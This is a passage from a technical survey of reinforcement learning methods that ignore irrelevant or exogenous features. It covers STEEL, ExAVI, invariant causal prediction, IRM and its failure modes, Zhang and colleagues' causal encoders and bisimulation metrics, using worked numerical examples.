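A robot often can't return to its starting state without human help. Levine, Stone and Zhang (2024), in *Learning a Fast Mixing Exogenous Block MDP using a Single Trajectory*, removed the need for resets with an algorithm called STEEL, which repeats a short sequence of actions. Because the task part is deterministic and has a finite number of states, it must eventually enter a cycle, and from then on the agent sees the same task states at regular intervals. The television's picture keeps changing, and after a period called the mixing time it is almost unrelated to the earlier one.

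STEEL tests whether two sets of images show the same state by trying to train a classifier to separate them. Some classifier in its collection can do this if the states differ, but almost certainly none can if the sets show the same state with unrelated backgrounds. STEEL then chooses a new sequence of actions that is guaranteed to leave the part of the map it has already built, and continues until the map is complete.

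Up to a further logarithmic factor, learning the map takes on the order of

$$N D\,|\mathcal S|^2 |A| \log\frac{|F|}{\delta} + |\mathcal S||A|\,t_{\text{mix}}\log\frac{N|F|}{\delta}$$

steps. Here $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of task states, $N$ an upper limit on it that the user supplies, $D$ the largest number of moves between any two states, $|A|$ the number of actions, $|F|$ the number of candidate classifiers and $t_{\text{mix}}$ an upper limit on the mixing time. Training an accurate encoder adds further terms. The number of possible television pictures doesn't appear at all, but a programme that takes hours to become unrelated to its earlier pictures would be costly.

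Levine and colleagues tested STEEL on a combination lock with 40 states, where one wrong action sends the agent back to the start. Each observation was a string of 512 bits, most of which changed independently of the agent. An agent acting at random would have about a one in $10^{12}$ chance of getting through the lock in one attempt. STEEL learned the whole lock in 7.9 million steps. In another test, the agent moved through a maze with 68 positions, shown alongside eight copies that each contained a randomly moving decoy. The decoys could be arranged in about $4.6 \times 10^{14}$ ways. STEEL found the correct encoder and map in all 20 runs. When the maze and starting position were fixed, each run took 41 million steps.

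Earlier methods with no guarantee on how much data they need took only about 1,000 to 10,000 steps on the same maze. The method with the guarantee therefore needed at least 4,000 times as much data. The candidate classifiers were also very simple, each reading a single entry of the observation. A neural network that has to find a robot arm in a photograph would be chosen from a far larger set of candidates.

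*The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a guarantee for images when the task part responds to actions with some randomness. According to the paper, earlier online algorithms needed either deterministic dynamics or observations already divided into factors, as in ExoRL. But the new algorithm has to be able to return to any observation it has seen, which is possible in a simulator but generally not with a physical robot.

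### When the exogenous part affects the reward

In all of these methods, the agent can discard the exogenous part because it has no effect on the reward. A share price is exogenous for a small investor, but an investor who ignored it would trade badly. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* argues that earlier methods that filter out exogenous variables may lose useful information and produce poor policies. This criticism applies to trading but not to problems that meet ExoRL's assumptions, where the reward depends only on what the agent keeps.

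*Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* shows that an agent can save data while keeping every feature. It divides the state into a controllable part and an exogenous part:

$$p(s' \mid s,a) = p_{\text{con}}(s'_{\text{con}} \mid s_{\text{con}}, s_{\text{exo}}, a)\;p_{\text{exo}}(s'_{\text{exo}} \mid s_{\text{exo}}).$$

The exogenous part may affect both the controllable part and the reward, unlike in ExoRL. In a reservoir, for example, tomorrow's water level is today's level plus the natural inflow minus what the operator releases. The operator can't change the inflow but has to plan for it.

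The paper assumes that the agent knows the reward function and $p_{\text{con}}$ in advance. This is reasonable for the reservoir, where $p_{\text{con}}$ is simple arithmetic. The agent only has to learn how the inflow changes from day to day. It sees the inflow however much water it releases, so it has no reason to explore. One of the paper's algorithms, ExAVI, estimates the exogenous probabilities from counts, combines them with the known dynamics and always follows the policy that looks best. The other, ExAQ, keeps a table of estimated returns. After each change in the exogenous part, it updates the entries for every controllable state and action, including those the agent did not try. With 50 water levels and 4 possible releases, it updates 200 entries after each day's inflow, whereas ordinary Q-learning, which also uses such a table, would update one.

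The paper measures performance by regret, the total return an agent loses over $K$ episodes compared with the best policy. Let $S_{\text{exo}}$ and $S_{\text{con}}$ be the numbers of exogenous and controllable states. Up to logarithms, the regret bounds are:

| | Leading term | Lower-order term |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose method (UCBVI) | $H^2\sqrt{S_{\text{exo}}S_{\text{con}}AK}$ | $H^3(S_{\text{exo}}S_{\text{con}})^2A$ |
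| ExAVI | $H^2\sqrt{S_{\text{exo}}K}$ | $H^3S_{\text{exo}}^2$ |

In the reservoir example, $S_{\text{con}}=50$ and $A=4$, so the leading term for ExAVI is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{200}$, or about 14, after the same number of episodes. The leading term of average regret per episode shrinks as $1/\sqrt{K}$ over $K$ episodes, so the general-purpose method needs $50 \times 4 = 200$ times as many episodes to reach the same average. The number of exogenous states cancels out. The lower-order term, which matters most early in training, is smaller for ExAVI by a factor of $50^2 \times 4 = 10{,}000$.

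The paper also proves that no algorithm can guarantee regret of lower order than $\sqrt{S_{\text{exo}}K}$ on all such problems. In its hard example, the environment moves at random to one of many states, each with its own biased coin, and the agent bets on how that coin will land. Learning about one coin doesn't help with the others. This lower bound matches ExAVI's upper bound in the number of exogenous states and episodes, but the factor $H^2$ might still be reducible.

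The 200-fold saving comes from comparing an agent that knows how its actions work with one that has to learn this from scratch, so it doesn't measure the gain from knowing only which variables the agent can't control. A fairer comparison would give a general-purpose method the same knowledge of the controllable dynamics.

The experiments have the same limitation. In one, a taxi carries passengers around a five-by-five grid, where traffic blocks three points at random. ExAVI converged within a few episodes, while UCBVI took thousands. But ExAVI was given the rules for the taxi's movement, so it only had to learn the traffic, which was a set of independent coin flips. In a trading task with 101 possible stock holdings and 1,000 prices, ExAQ converged within roughly 10 to 100 episodes, while ordinary Q-learning improved slowly. PPO, a widely used neural-network method, reached a return similar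 to ExAQ's but was unstable. In a simulated lift, ExAVI reached a return of about 350, while UCBVI stayed near 250. All results are averages over ten runs.

*Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* reached a related bound a few months earlier, also for agents that know the reward function and the controllable dynamics. Its bound for the tabular case, $H^2S_{\text{exo}}\sqrt{K}$, is weaker because it grows with the number of exogenous states instead of the square root of that number. With 1,000 prices, the difference is a factor of about 32. On small random problems, the paper's purely greedy algorithm had lower regret than a version with an incentive to explore.

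The same paper proves that the advance knowledge is essential. If either the controllable dynamics or the reward function is unknown, every algorithm that never explores has some problem on which its regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes, so its average performance never approaches the best. Suppose the reservoir has another gate that the operator wrongly believes hardly opens. A greedy operator will never use that gate, and so will never discover the mistake, however much rainfall data is collected.

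### Why compact features may not be enough

The controllable part of the state can also be continuous, like a water level. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* handles this case by estimating future reward as a weighted sum of a few features. If the features can express the true values exactly and some further conditions hold, the regret bound depends on the number of features and not on the number of water levels. If the features can't express the values exactly, the bound gains a term proportional to the approximation error times the number of episodes.

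A small approximation error can do much more damage when the agent doesn't know the reward function. Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) proved in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* that an agent can have good features and still need a number of episodes that grows exponentially with the length of the task. With $m$ features and $H$ steps, this can happen once the error reaches the order of $\sqrt{H/m}$, even if the features can approximate every policy's expected return to within that error. It can happen even when transitions are deterministic and the agent knows them all, so that only the reward is unknown.

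A branching path shows how this is possible. An agent that turns left or right 20 times reaches one of about a million endpoints, only one of which has a reward. Each endpoint has its own list of $m$ numerical features, chosen so that any two lists are nearly perpendicular. A weighted sum of an endpoint's features, with the rewarded endpoint's list as the weights, is then 1 at the rewarded endpoint and nearly 0 at all the others. Ignoring constants, 2,000 features are enough to keep the error at 0.1. A good approximation exists, but the agent can't find it without knowing where the reward is. The agent learns almost nothing about the other endpoints from visiting an empty one, so it has to search through them.

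Du and colleagues prove a similar result for features from which a linear rule picks the best action every time, with a clear margin. Such a rule would be easy to learn from labelled examples. They show that learning by imitation can therefore require exponentially less data than reinforcement learning, because an expert's demonstrations lead to the reward and the agent doesn't have to search for it.

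The result matters for causal encoders because the savings in ExoRL and STEEL depend on the number of distinct task states. An encoder can reduce an image to 50 numbers and still distinguish a million endpoints. Selecting the right causal variables does not reduce that number if the task itself requires a long search.

These are worst-case results, though. They prove that some tasks are hard to learn with such features, and Du and colleagues argue that such tasks exist for almost any feature extractor, but this doesn't mean that most tasks are hard. Earlier work they cite shows that learning is efficient in deterministic problems if a weighted sum of the features gives the best achievable returns exactly. Learning can also be efficient with approximate features if the agent can start from situations that cover those a good policy would visit. Causal selection could help by making the features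 more accurate, but only if it brings the error below the threshold.

### One causal model for many environments

The savings described so far are all within one environment. *Provably Efficient Causal Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Systematic Generalization* (Mutti, De Santi et al., 2022) analyzes how much data an agent needs from a few environments before it can plan in any other environment of the same family. The agent collects its data without rewards. It then receives a reward function and must produce a good policy for a new environment with no further trials, so the guarantee is about zero-shot transfer.

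In their model, each environment has its own causal graph from present features and actions to the next features. The agent keeps the arrows that all the training environments share and estimates one set of probabilities for them from the combined data. The guarantee relies on these conditions:

- Each next feature has at most $Z$ shared direct causes.
- The training environments have no arrows in common except those that the whole family shares.
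- Differences between the training environments average out.
- The shared model's probabilities differ from those of any environment by at most $\lambda$.
- The agent can place a training environment in any state before trying an action.

Finding the arrows takes far fewer samples than estimating the probabilities attached to them. With 20 features of 10 values each, one action variable, at most two causes per feature and a tolerance of 0.1, the bound for finding the graph is about 9,000 samples, ignoring constants. The bound for estimating the probabilities is about $8 \times 10^{12}$. For the full task of planning in new environments, the bound contains the factor $n^{5Z+3}$, where $n$ is the number of values per feature and $Z$ is the maximum number of causes per feature. With two causes, this factor is 8,192 for on-off features and $10^{13}$ for features with 10 values. A sparse graph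 prevents the bound from growing exponentially with the total number of features, but each additional cause multiplies this factor by $n^5$.

Mutti and colleagues guarantee a policy within $\varepsilon_\lambda + \varepsilon$ of the best. More training data reduces $\varepsilon$ but not $\varepsilon_\lambda$, which comes from the differences between environments. The agent can reduce $\varepsilon_\lambda$ only with data from the new environment.

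They motivate the method with the idea that causal structure still holds when its details change, as when an agent moves underwater instead of through air. Their guarantee also depends on how much the details change. Two robot arms with strong and weak motors have the same causal graph, since the command affects the position in both, but the same command moves them by different amounts. If the difference is large, so is $\lambda$, and the guarantee becomes weak. Having the right graph may still help an agent relearn the motor, but this theorem doesn't quantify how much data that would save.

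### Which assumptions carry each saving

| Result | What the agent saves | What the saving depends on |
|---|---|---|
| ExoRL | Data that would grow with the number of irrelevant factors | A ready-made list of factors, a small task part that is independent of the rest and determines the reward, and no very rare task states |
| STEEL | Data that would grow with the number of possible backgrounds | Deterministic task dynamics, backgrounds that change quickly enough and a suitable collection of classifiers |
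| ExAVI and ExAQ | Exploration of the controllable part | Advance knowledge of the reward and of how actions work |
| Mutti and colleagues | All trials in a new environment | A sparse graph, nearly equal probabilities across environments and the ability to set the state during training |

ExoRL and STEEL save data by discarding features, but both require the discarded features to change independently of the task. The room with the timer breaks this condition, so ExoRL's formula holds there only if the television counts as part of the task. The task part then has as many states as the full problem, so the bound offers no saving in the kind of room where an agent is most likely to mistake the television for a useful feature.

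## Finding features whose predictions hold in every environment

An agent with data only from the room with the timer can't tell whether to rely on the target or the news. If it also has data from a second room, where the timer starts a cartoon instead, it can learn that the target still predicts which arm positions earn reward and the news no longer does. Several methods compare environments in this way to find features relevant to reward, whether or not the agent can control them.

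### Testing every set of features

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, introduced the original method, invariant causal prediction. They assume that an outcome $Y$, such as the reward, follows the same rule in every environment:

$$Y = g(X_{S^*}, \varepsilon).$$

Here $S^*$ is the set of direct causes of $Y$, and $\varepsilon$ is noise independent of those causes, with the same distribution in every environment. The distribution of the features may differ between environments. The assumption holds if the environments differ only through interventions on variables other than $Y$, and if no hidden variable affects both $Y$ and its causes.

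Nobody knows $S^*$ in advance, so the method tries every possible set of features. In its faster version, it works as follows:

1. It takes a set of features and fits one regression that predicts $Y$ from them, using the data from all environments together.
2. It compares the prediction errors between environments. If their mean or variance differs significantly, it rejects the set.
3. It repeats this for every other set, including the empty set, which predicts the same value of $Y$ every time.
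4. It returns only the features that appear in all the sets it did not reject.

The last step guarantees that if the test wrongly rejects a valid set with probability at most $\alpha$, the method returns only direct causes with probability at least $1-\alpha$. This holds because the true set $S^*$ is one of the sets tested and passes with probability at least $1-\alpha$. When it passes, a feature outside it can't belong to every accepted set.

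This guarantee holds however the environments differ, but it only protects against including wrong features, so a method that always returned no features would also satisfy it. With data from a single environment, the empty set always counts as valid, so invariant causal prediction returns no features.

Recovering all the direct causes requires environments that differ in particular ways. For linear models with Gaussian noise, Peters and colleagues prove that intervening separately on every variable except the outcome is enough, provided that each intervention changes the variable's average or its noise level. A single extra environment that disturbs all these variables at once by random amounts is also enough. In some causal graphs, intervening on one particular cause is enough. Intervening on a variable unconnected to all the others does not help identify the causes.

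The search takes a lot of computation because $n$ features have $2^n$ subsets, which is about a million for 20 features and a billion for 30. The user can limit the size of the subsets or first discard features that don't help to predict $Y$ in the combined data, but neither step makes the method suitable for the thousands of pixels in an image.

### One stable feature and one that changes scale

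A small example shows what an agent gains and loses by using only invariant features. Suppose a controller has to estimate a pole's angle $s$, which has mean 0 and variance 1. One sensor gives $c$, which is $s$ plus independent noise of variance 0.25. Another gives $d = ks$ without noise, but the scale $k$ depends on the environment. The controller trains on equal amounts of data from environments with $k=1$ and $k=2$.

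Ordinary least squares on the pooled data gives the estimate $0.286c + 0.429d$. Its mean squared error in an environment with scale $k$ is

$$(0.714 - 0.429k)^2 + 0.020.$$

The average over the two training environments is 0.071. The best estimate for a controller that uses $c$ alone is $0.8c$, which has an error of 0.20 at any scale.

| Scale $k$ | Error of pooled estimate | Error using $c$ alone |
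|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.531 | 0.200 |
| 1 (training) | 0.102 | 0.200 |
| 1.5 | 0.026 | 0.200 |
| 2 (training) | 0.041 | 0.200 |
| 2.5 | 0.148 | 0.200 |
| 3 | 0.347 | 0.200 |
| 5 | 2.061 | 0.200 |

The pooled estimate is better for every $k$ between about 0.68 and 2.66, which extends well beyond the training scales on both sides. At $k=1.5$ its error is about an eighth of the invariant estimate's. Invariance helps only when the shift is large. Using $c$ alone limits the damage at $k=5$, but it makes the controller worse in both training environments.

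The calculation also assumes that the controller can't adapt. Within any one environment, a controller that knows $k$ can compute $s$ exactly from $d$, and it could work out $k$ from a single example with a known, non-zero angle. A controller that had discarded $d$ could not use that example. Discarding $d$ therefore makes more sense for zero-shot transfer than for few-shot transfer.

Invariant causal prediction returns only the features that belong to every set it accepts, and here it returns neither sensor. It rejects every set that contains $d$ and accepts $\{c\}$, but it also accepts the empty set, because $s$ has the same mean and variance in both environments.

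This caution is justified, because $c$ measures the angle and does not cause it. If the variance of $s$ rose to 4 in a third environment, the best weight on $c$ would rise from 0.8 to 0.94, and $c$ would fail the test too. If $c$ did cause $s$, through the rule $s = 0.8c$ plus noise of variance 0.2, the training data would look the same. But if the variance of $c$ then rose from 1.25 to 5 in the second environment, the weight would stay at 0.8 and the error at 0.20, while the variance of $s$ would rise to 3.4. The empty set would then fail, and the method would return $c$. Comparing environments can therefore distinguish a cause from a variable that is merely correlated with the target only when something disturbs the cause.

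### Learning the features as well

No pixel in a photograph causes another, so the variables that obey stable rules have to be extracted first. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, proposed to learn them. In their method, usually shortened to IRM, an encoder $\Phi$ turns the input into features, and a predictor $w$ turns the features into an estimate of the outcome. With $R^e$ for the average error in environment $e$, the objective is

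$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{such that } w \text{ minimises } R^e(w \circ \Phi) \text{ in every training environment } e.$$

The condition after "such that" rules out features whose best predictor differs between environments. In the example, the best weight on $d$ is 1 in one environment and 0.5 in the other, so no single $w$ is best in both.

IRM relaxes invariant causal prediction. It doesn't need a list of meaningful variables or a search through sets of them. It requires only that the average outcome for given features stay the same across environments, so the amount of noise around that average may vary. If several representations satisfy this condition, IRM uses the one with the lowest training error instead of keeping only what they have in common. These changes remove the guarantee against including wrong features.

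With linear encoders and predictors, IRM solves the two-sensor example by choosing $0.8c$. The constant estimate also satisfies the condition, but its error is 1. Two mixtures, roughly $0.95c - 0.30d$ and $-0.65c + 0.76d$, happen to need no correction at both $k=1$ and $k=2$, so they satisfy the condition too. IRM rejects them because their average error is 0.5, which is higher than that of $0.8c$. Both mixtures fail the condition at $k=3$, so IRM would choose the wrong features in a problem where such a mixture had the lowest error.

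The condition is hard to enforce because each candidate encoder requires a separate search for the best predictor in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore used a simpler version, IRMv1, in which the encoder produces the final estimate and the predictor only multiplies it by 1:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_e \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1} R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\|^2 \right].$$

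The gradient measures how quickly the error in one environment would change if all the estimates were scaled up or down slightly. It is zero when no such rescaling helps. The pooled estimate in the example is too small on average at $k=1$ and too large at $k=2$, so it is penalized in both. Under this objective, $0.8c$ scores better than the pooled estimate if $\lambda$ is above about 0.95, and worse if $\lambda$ is lower.

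Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on artificial data with ten causal and ten non-causal features, using 1,000 samples from each of three environments. IRM recovered the correct weights more accurately than pooled training in all eight versions of the problem, usually by orders of magnitude. Invariant causal prediction tended to reject the true causes along with the non-causal features.

### Where the penalty fails

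The best-known test of IRM is Coloured MNIST. A network must decide whether a handwritten digit is below five. Each digit is red or green, and in training the colour predicts the label better than the shape does. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduced this task to two bits, one for shape and one for colour, so they could calculate the best solutions exactly.

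In the original set-up, shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in every environment. Colour agrees 90% and 80% of the time in the two training environments, but only 10% in the test environment. The pooled predictor uses colour and is wrong 90% of the time in the test environment. IRM and the simplified version that only checks for rescaling both use shape.

Kamath and colleagues then made shape a better predictor of the label than colour. Shape now agrees with the label 90% of the time, while colour agrees 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments and 10% in the test environment. The entries below are half the mean squared error.

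| Predictor | First training environment | Second training environment | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Simplified IRM | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The simplified version does worse in the test than training with no penalty. It uses a mixture of shape and colour that needs no rescaling in either training environment, like the odd mixtures in the two-sensor example, but with a lower training error than shape alone. Full IRM excludes this mixture because a predictor that could adjust each estimate separately would still improve on it. The failure persists even with unlimited data and infinitely many training environments. All three predictors give the same yes-or-no answers here, so the worse result comes from how confident the predictions are. An agent that plans with estimated values may still choose badly when those estimates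 are too high or too low.

Full IRM can fail as well. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses a classification problem in which some features relate to the label in the same way in every environment, and $d_e$ unstable features relate to it differently in each. If the observation is a linear function of these features, IRM finds the best invariant predictor only when there are more than $d_e$ training environments. Each environment rules out one way of combining the unstable features. With too few environments, some combination still looks invariant in all of them, and IRM selects it because it lowers the training error. The two-sensor example meets the condition, since it has two environments and one unstable sensor. An image with 50 unstable features would need at least 51 environments.

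When the observation is a non-linear function of the features, more environments may not help. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the stable features near the training data and switches to the pooled solution everywhere else. The switch barely changes the IRM penalty, because almost no training examples fall where it happens. In a sufficiently different environment where the unstable features' relationship to the label is reversed, this predictor can be wrong more than 97% of the time. Their theorem shows that the IRM objective allows such a predictor, but not that a network would learn it in practice. The theorem also applies to several later variants of IRM.

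Training can also fail in the other direction, by discarding every feature, because a predictor that ignores its input trivially satisfies the invariance condition. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) trained IRMv1 with a penalty on an artificial classification task and two versions of Coloured MNIST. On all three, the loss was 0.69 in both training and testing, the same as for a classifier that always gives each answer a probability of 0.5. Predictors restricted to the right features had losses between 0.22 and 0.58. With another optimisation method, IRMv1 did use its input but relied partly on the unstable features. On an artificial regression task, its error was 0.23 in training and 0.62 in testing, compared with 0.16 and 1.37 for pooled training and 0.46 in both for a predictor restricted to the right features. With this optimisation method, the paper's alternative objective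 came close to the results for the right features on all four tasks.

### How many examples invariance costs

*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compares how much data IRM and pooled training need. Which method needs less depends on why the environments differ. If the best prediction from all the inputs together is the same in every environment, both methods approach the same solution, and neither clearly needs less data.

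If a hidden common cause links an input to the outcome, or if the input is an effect of the outcome, pooled training settles on the wrong answer however much data it gets. For problems that follow linear or polynomial rules, IRM comes within a distance of order $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ of the right predictor with about

$$\frac{16L'^4}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{2|H|}{\delta}$$

examples. Here $\epsilon$ is the amount of penalty that the user tolerates, $L'$ is a limit on the gradients, $|H|$ is the number of candidate encoders and $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. To halve the distance, the user has to divide $\epsilon$ by 4, which multiplies the number of examples by 16. The guarantee also requires a number of environments of the order of $n^p$, where $n$ is the number of inputs and $p$ is the degree of the polynomial. With 20 inputs and a quadratic rule, that is 400 environments, ignoring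 constants.

Ahuja and colleagues tested this on four versions of Coloured MNIST. When the link between colour and label came from biased selection of examples, neither method was clearly better. In the other three versions, where the link came from hidden common causes, effects of the label, or both, IRM did much better in new environments, and pooled training did poorly however much data it had. These results concern labelled examples, whereas a reinforcement-learning agent also has to explore to collect its data, and the bound doesn't account for that exploration.

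### Working back from the reward

Zhang and colleagues brought these ideas into reinforcement learning. An agent needs the ancestors of the reward as well as its direct causes, and one run of invariant causal prediction finds only direct causes. Their linear algorithm therefore runs it repeatedly. It stores the agent's experience with a label for the environment each step came from, and then proceeds backwards:

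1. It runs invariant causal prediction with the reward as the outcome and keeps the features it finds.
2. It takes each of those features in turn, treats the feature's next value as the outcome, and looks for the present features that cause it.
3. It repeats this for every newly found feature and stops when no new ones appear.

In the workbench example, the first run should find the positions of the arm and the target. A later run on the target's next position should find the battery level of its motor. There may be several runs, and each could produce an error, so Zhang and colleagues divide the permitted error rate $\alpha$ by the number of features $n$ in each run.

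The number of tests still grows exponentially with the number of features. With 20 features, the algorithm might need 21 runs of about a million tests each. It assumes that rewards and the next step's features are linear functions of the current features.

The environments must meet two requirements that are hard to reconcile. For the selected features to form a sound state abstraction across all the environments together, the interventions must not target the reward's ancestors, because changing how an ancestor behaves changes the task. But the conditions Zhang and colleagues borrow to guarantee that the search finds every cause include interventions on those ancestors. If nothing upstream of the reward differs between environments and the agent behaves identically in all of them, the reward has the same distribution everywhere, so the empty set passes and the search ends with no features,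 as it did with the two sensors. An agent might avoid this by starting from different states or following different policies in different environments, which would vary the ancestors' values without changing how they work.

Too little variety in the training environments can also leave a useless feature in the representation. Zhang and colleagues describe a variable that never changes during training. Adding it to the right features still gives a sound abstraction for the training environments, but the abstraction fails in a new environment where the variable changes.

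### The neural version

For images, Zhang and colleagues replaced the search with a neural network that has shared and environment-specific parts. A shared encoder extracts the features that ought to matter in every environment. A shared dynamics model predicts their next values, and a shared reward model predicts the reward from them. Each environment also has its own encoder and dynamics model for everything else, such as the colour of the background. A decoder combines both sets of predicted features to reconstruct the next image.

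The decoder alone would not stop the background from leaking into the shared features. The network therefore includes a classifier that tries to guess from the shared features which environment they came from, while the shared encoder learns to make that guess as uncertain as possible. Training two networks against each other in this way is called adversarial training. The full objective is

$$J = J_D + \alpha_R J_R - \alpha_C H,$$

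where $J_D$ is the error in predicting the next image, $J_R$ is the error in predicting the reward, $H$ is the classifier's uncertainty, and $\alpha_R$ and $\alpha_C$ set the relative weights.

The classifier trains the features to have the same distribution in every environment, whereas IRM requires only that their relation to the outcome stay the same. Arjovsky and colleagues had warned that matching distributions can enforce the wrong kind of invariance, because a true cause may take different values in different environments. If the target on the workbench is usually on the left in one room and on the right in another, its position helps to identify the room. The adversarial term would then train the encoder to discard the target's position, although the arm needs it, and only the reward and image terms would counteract this. The method suits environments that look different but have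 about the same distribution of task states.

### What the value bound guarantees

Zhang and colleagues also limit how far the learned model can misjudge a policy. Let $Q^\pi(x,a)$ be the true expected return from taking action $a$ at observation $x$ and then following policy $\pi$, and let $\bar Q^\pi$ be the return that the learned model predicts. Then

$$\left| Q^\pi(x,a) - \bar Q^\pi(\phi(x),a) \right| \le \frac{J_R^\infty + \gamma L J_D^\infty}{1-\gamma}.$$

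$J_R^\infty$ is the model's largest error in predicting a reward, and $J_D^\infty$ is its largest error in predicting the next features, measured as a distance between probability distributions. $L$ is an upper bound on how steeply the policy's value can change as the features change, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

The bound adds up the model's errors over time. In one step, the model's reward prediction can be off by at most $J_R^\infty$. Its prediction of the next features can also be wrong, which changes the estimated future value by at most $L J_D^\infty$ before discounting by $\gamma$. The same errors can occur at every later step, and their discounted sum gives the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$.

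With $\gamma = 0.99$, $L = 1$ and both errors at 0.01, the limit is about 2. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, returns can reach 100, so this is a useful guarantee. If both errors are 0.1 and $L$ is 10, the limit is 109, which isn't useful because it is larger than any possible return.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the errors should shrink with the total number of samples from all training environments, rather than with the number of environments. This would improve on earlier bounds, which depend on how many environments the agent has seen. But ordinary learning theory limits the average error on data like the training data, while $J_R^\infty$ and $J_D^\infty$ are the largest errors over all observations, including those from environments the agent has never visited. A model trained on a million images from two rooms may still have a large error in a third. Another of their bounds limits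 the model's error in a new environment by its training error plus a term that grows with the distance between the feature distributions of the old and new environments.

### Backgrounds, cameras and a multiplied sensor

Zhang and colleagues tested the linear algorithm on three variables. Each of the first two equals its own previous value plus noise, and the third equals the second variable's previous value plus noise. The noise differed across three training environments. The algorithm kept the first two variables and dropped the third, which does not affect any later values. The researchers then fitted one linear predictor to the selected variables and another to all three, and set the third variable to new values by intervention.

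The first predictor showed no generalisation error. The second predictor's error grew without limit as the third variable moved further from its usual range. Even a tiny weight on that variable, learned from chance patterns in the data, causes this. A weight of 0.01 shifts the prediction by about 0.01 when the variable is near 1, but by 10 when the variable is 1,000. The test demonstrates the mechanism in a case built to satisfy the algorithm's assumptions.

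Zhang and colleagues tested the neural version on Cheetah Run, a simulated task in which a two-legged robot learns to run. They gave two training environments random background colours and measured the learned model's prediction error in two others. The method had lower error when trained on two environments than when trained on one, and lower error than an ordinary model trained on the pooled data. A version with IRM's gradient penalty started with a much higher error that fell only slowly, and they found it very brittle to tune. Kamath and colleagues likewise describe IRM as extremely fragile on finite samples.

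In a second Cheetah Run experiment, the agent learned to imitate an expert filmed from two camera angles and was tested on predicting the expert's actions from a third. Its error on the third angle rose during training, but much more slowly than the errors of networks trained on one environment or on the pooled data. The experiment measured prediction error, not reward, and de Haan and colleagues' Pong experiment had already shown that a more accurate imitator can play worse.

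Only the last experiment used the new method to train an agent by reinforcement learning. The agent had to swing a pole upright on a cart, using a list of state variables instead of images. Zhang and colleagues added a spurious input equal to one of the state variables times a multiplier, which was 1 and 2 in the two training environments and 3 in the test. They also added noise to the original variable, so the spurious copy was less noisy. The two-sensor example simplifies this set-up but has much more noise. The agent also received an environment label, so during training a network could in principle have recovered the exact state by dividing the copy by that environment's multiplier.

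The new method had a much smaller generalisation gap than a standard agent trained on the pooled data or an agent trained with IRM's penalty. The standard agent failed to generalise even without the added noise. A multiplier of 3 is just outside the range in which the pooled estimate is better in the two-sensor example. The test included no multiplier between 1 and 2, where an agent that used both inputs might have done better.

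The generalisation gap is the difference between training and test performance, so it can shrink because an agent does worse in training. It also doesn't measure how many interactions the agent needed. None of these experiments measured whether invariant features make an agent learn faster, and the method also has to train a decoder, a classifier and several dynamics models. The evidence supports better zero-shot transfer under shifts chosen to break a known spurious feature.

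Da Costa Cunha and colleagues reported a larger effect in a more recent experiment. They tested an agent called CausalPPO on CartPole with added spurious features and three variants of the physics, and reported that it reduced the performance gap by 99.8% to 100%. CausalPPO is built to ignore the spurious features, so the experiment measures what an agent gains when its designers already know which inputs to remove. Invariant prediction methods have to discover those inputs from the differences between environments.

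## Grouping observations by reward and consequences

An encoder can also learn which details to ignore from a single environment, by comparing observations instead of environments. If two observations would lead to the same rewards whatever the agent did next, the difference between them is irrelevant to the policy.

Bisimulation makes this idea exact. Two states are bisimilar if, under every action, they give the same reward and have the same probability of leading to each group of bisimilar states. Because the definition refers to itself, it covers distant consequences as well as immediate ones. It therefore separates a falling pole in CartPole from one that is swinging back upright, even when both earn the same reward now. The definition is also very strict, since a reward difference of a thousandth is enough to separate two states. A bisimulation metric replaces the yes-or-no answer with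 a distance:

$$d(s_1,s_2)=\max_a\Big[\,|R(s_1,a)-R(s_2,a)|+\gamma\,W\big(P(\cdot\mid s_1,a),\,P(\cdot\mid s_2,a)\big)\Big].$$

$W$ is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions over next states. It is the smallest average distance, measured by $d$, that can be achieved by pairing outcomes of the first distribution with outcomes of the second. Since $d$ appears on both sides of the formula, the calculation starts with every distance at zero and applies the formula repeatedly until the values settle.

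### Two pairs of images

Suppose two images of the workbench show the arm and the target in the same places, but the television shows the news in one and a film in the other. Any given action earns the same reward in both. The arm and target also have the same possible next positions, so each outcome with the news has a matching outcome with the film. The distance within every such pair starts at zero, so it remains zero after every pass. The two images therefore have distance zero. The same holds for two images that differ only in the indicator light.

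Now suppose the tip of the arm is at position 0 in both images, but the target is parked at 2 in one and at 5 in the other. The arm can move one unit per step or stay still, the reward is minus the gap between arm and target, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The rewards are −2 and −5, a difference of 3. If the arm stays still, the difference remains 3 at every step, and no other sequence of actions makes it larger. The distance is

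$$3+0.9\times3+0.9^2\times3+\dots=\frac{3}{1-0.9}=30.$$

The best policy moves the arm straight to the target in both cases rather than leaving it where it is. The reward differences are then 3, 3, 3, 2, 1 and 0 from there on, so the two best returns differ by about 10.2 after discounting. In general, the difference between the best returns from two states is never larger than their bisimulation distance, so states that are close together are nearly equally valuable.

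Bisimulation thus selects features by reward relevance. It keeps the target, which the agent can't control, and drops the light, which it can.

### Training an encoder to match the distances

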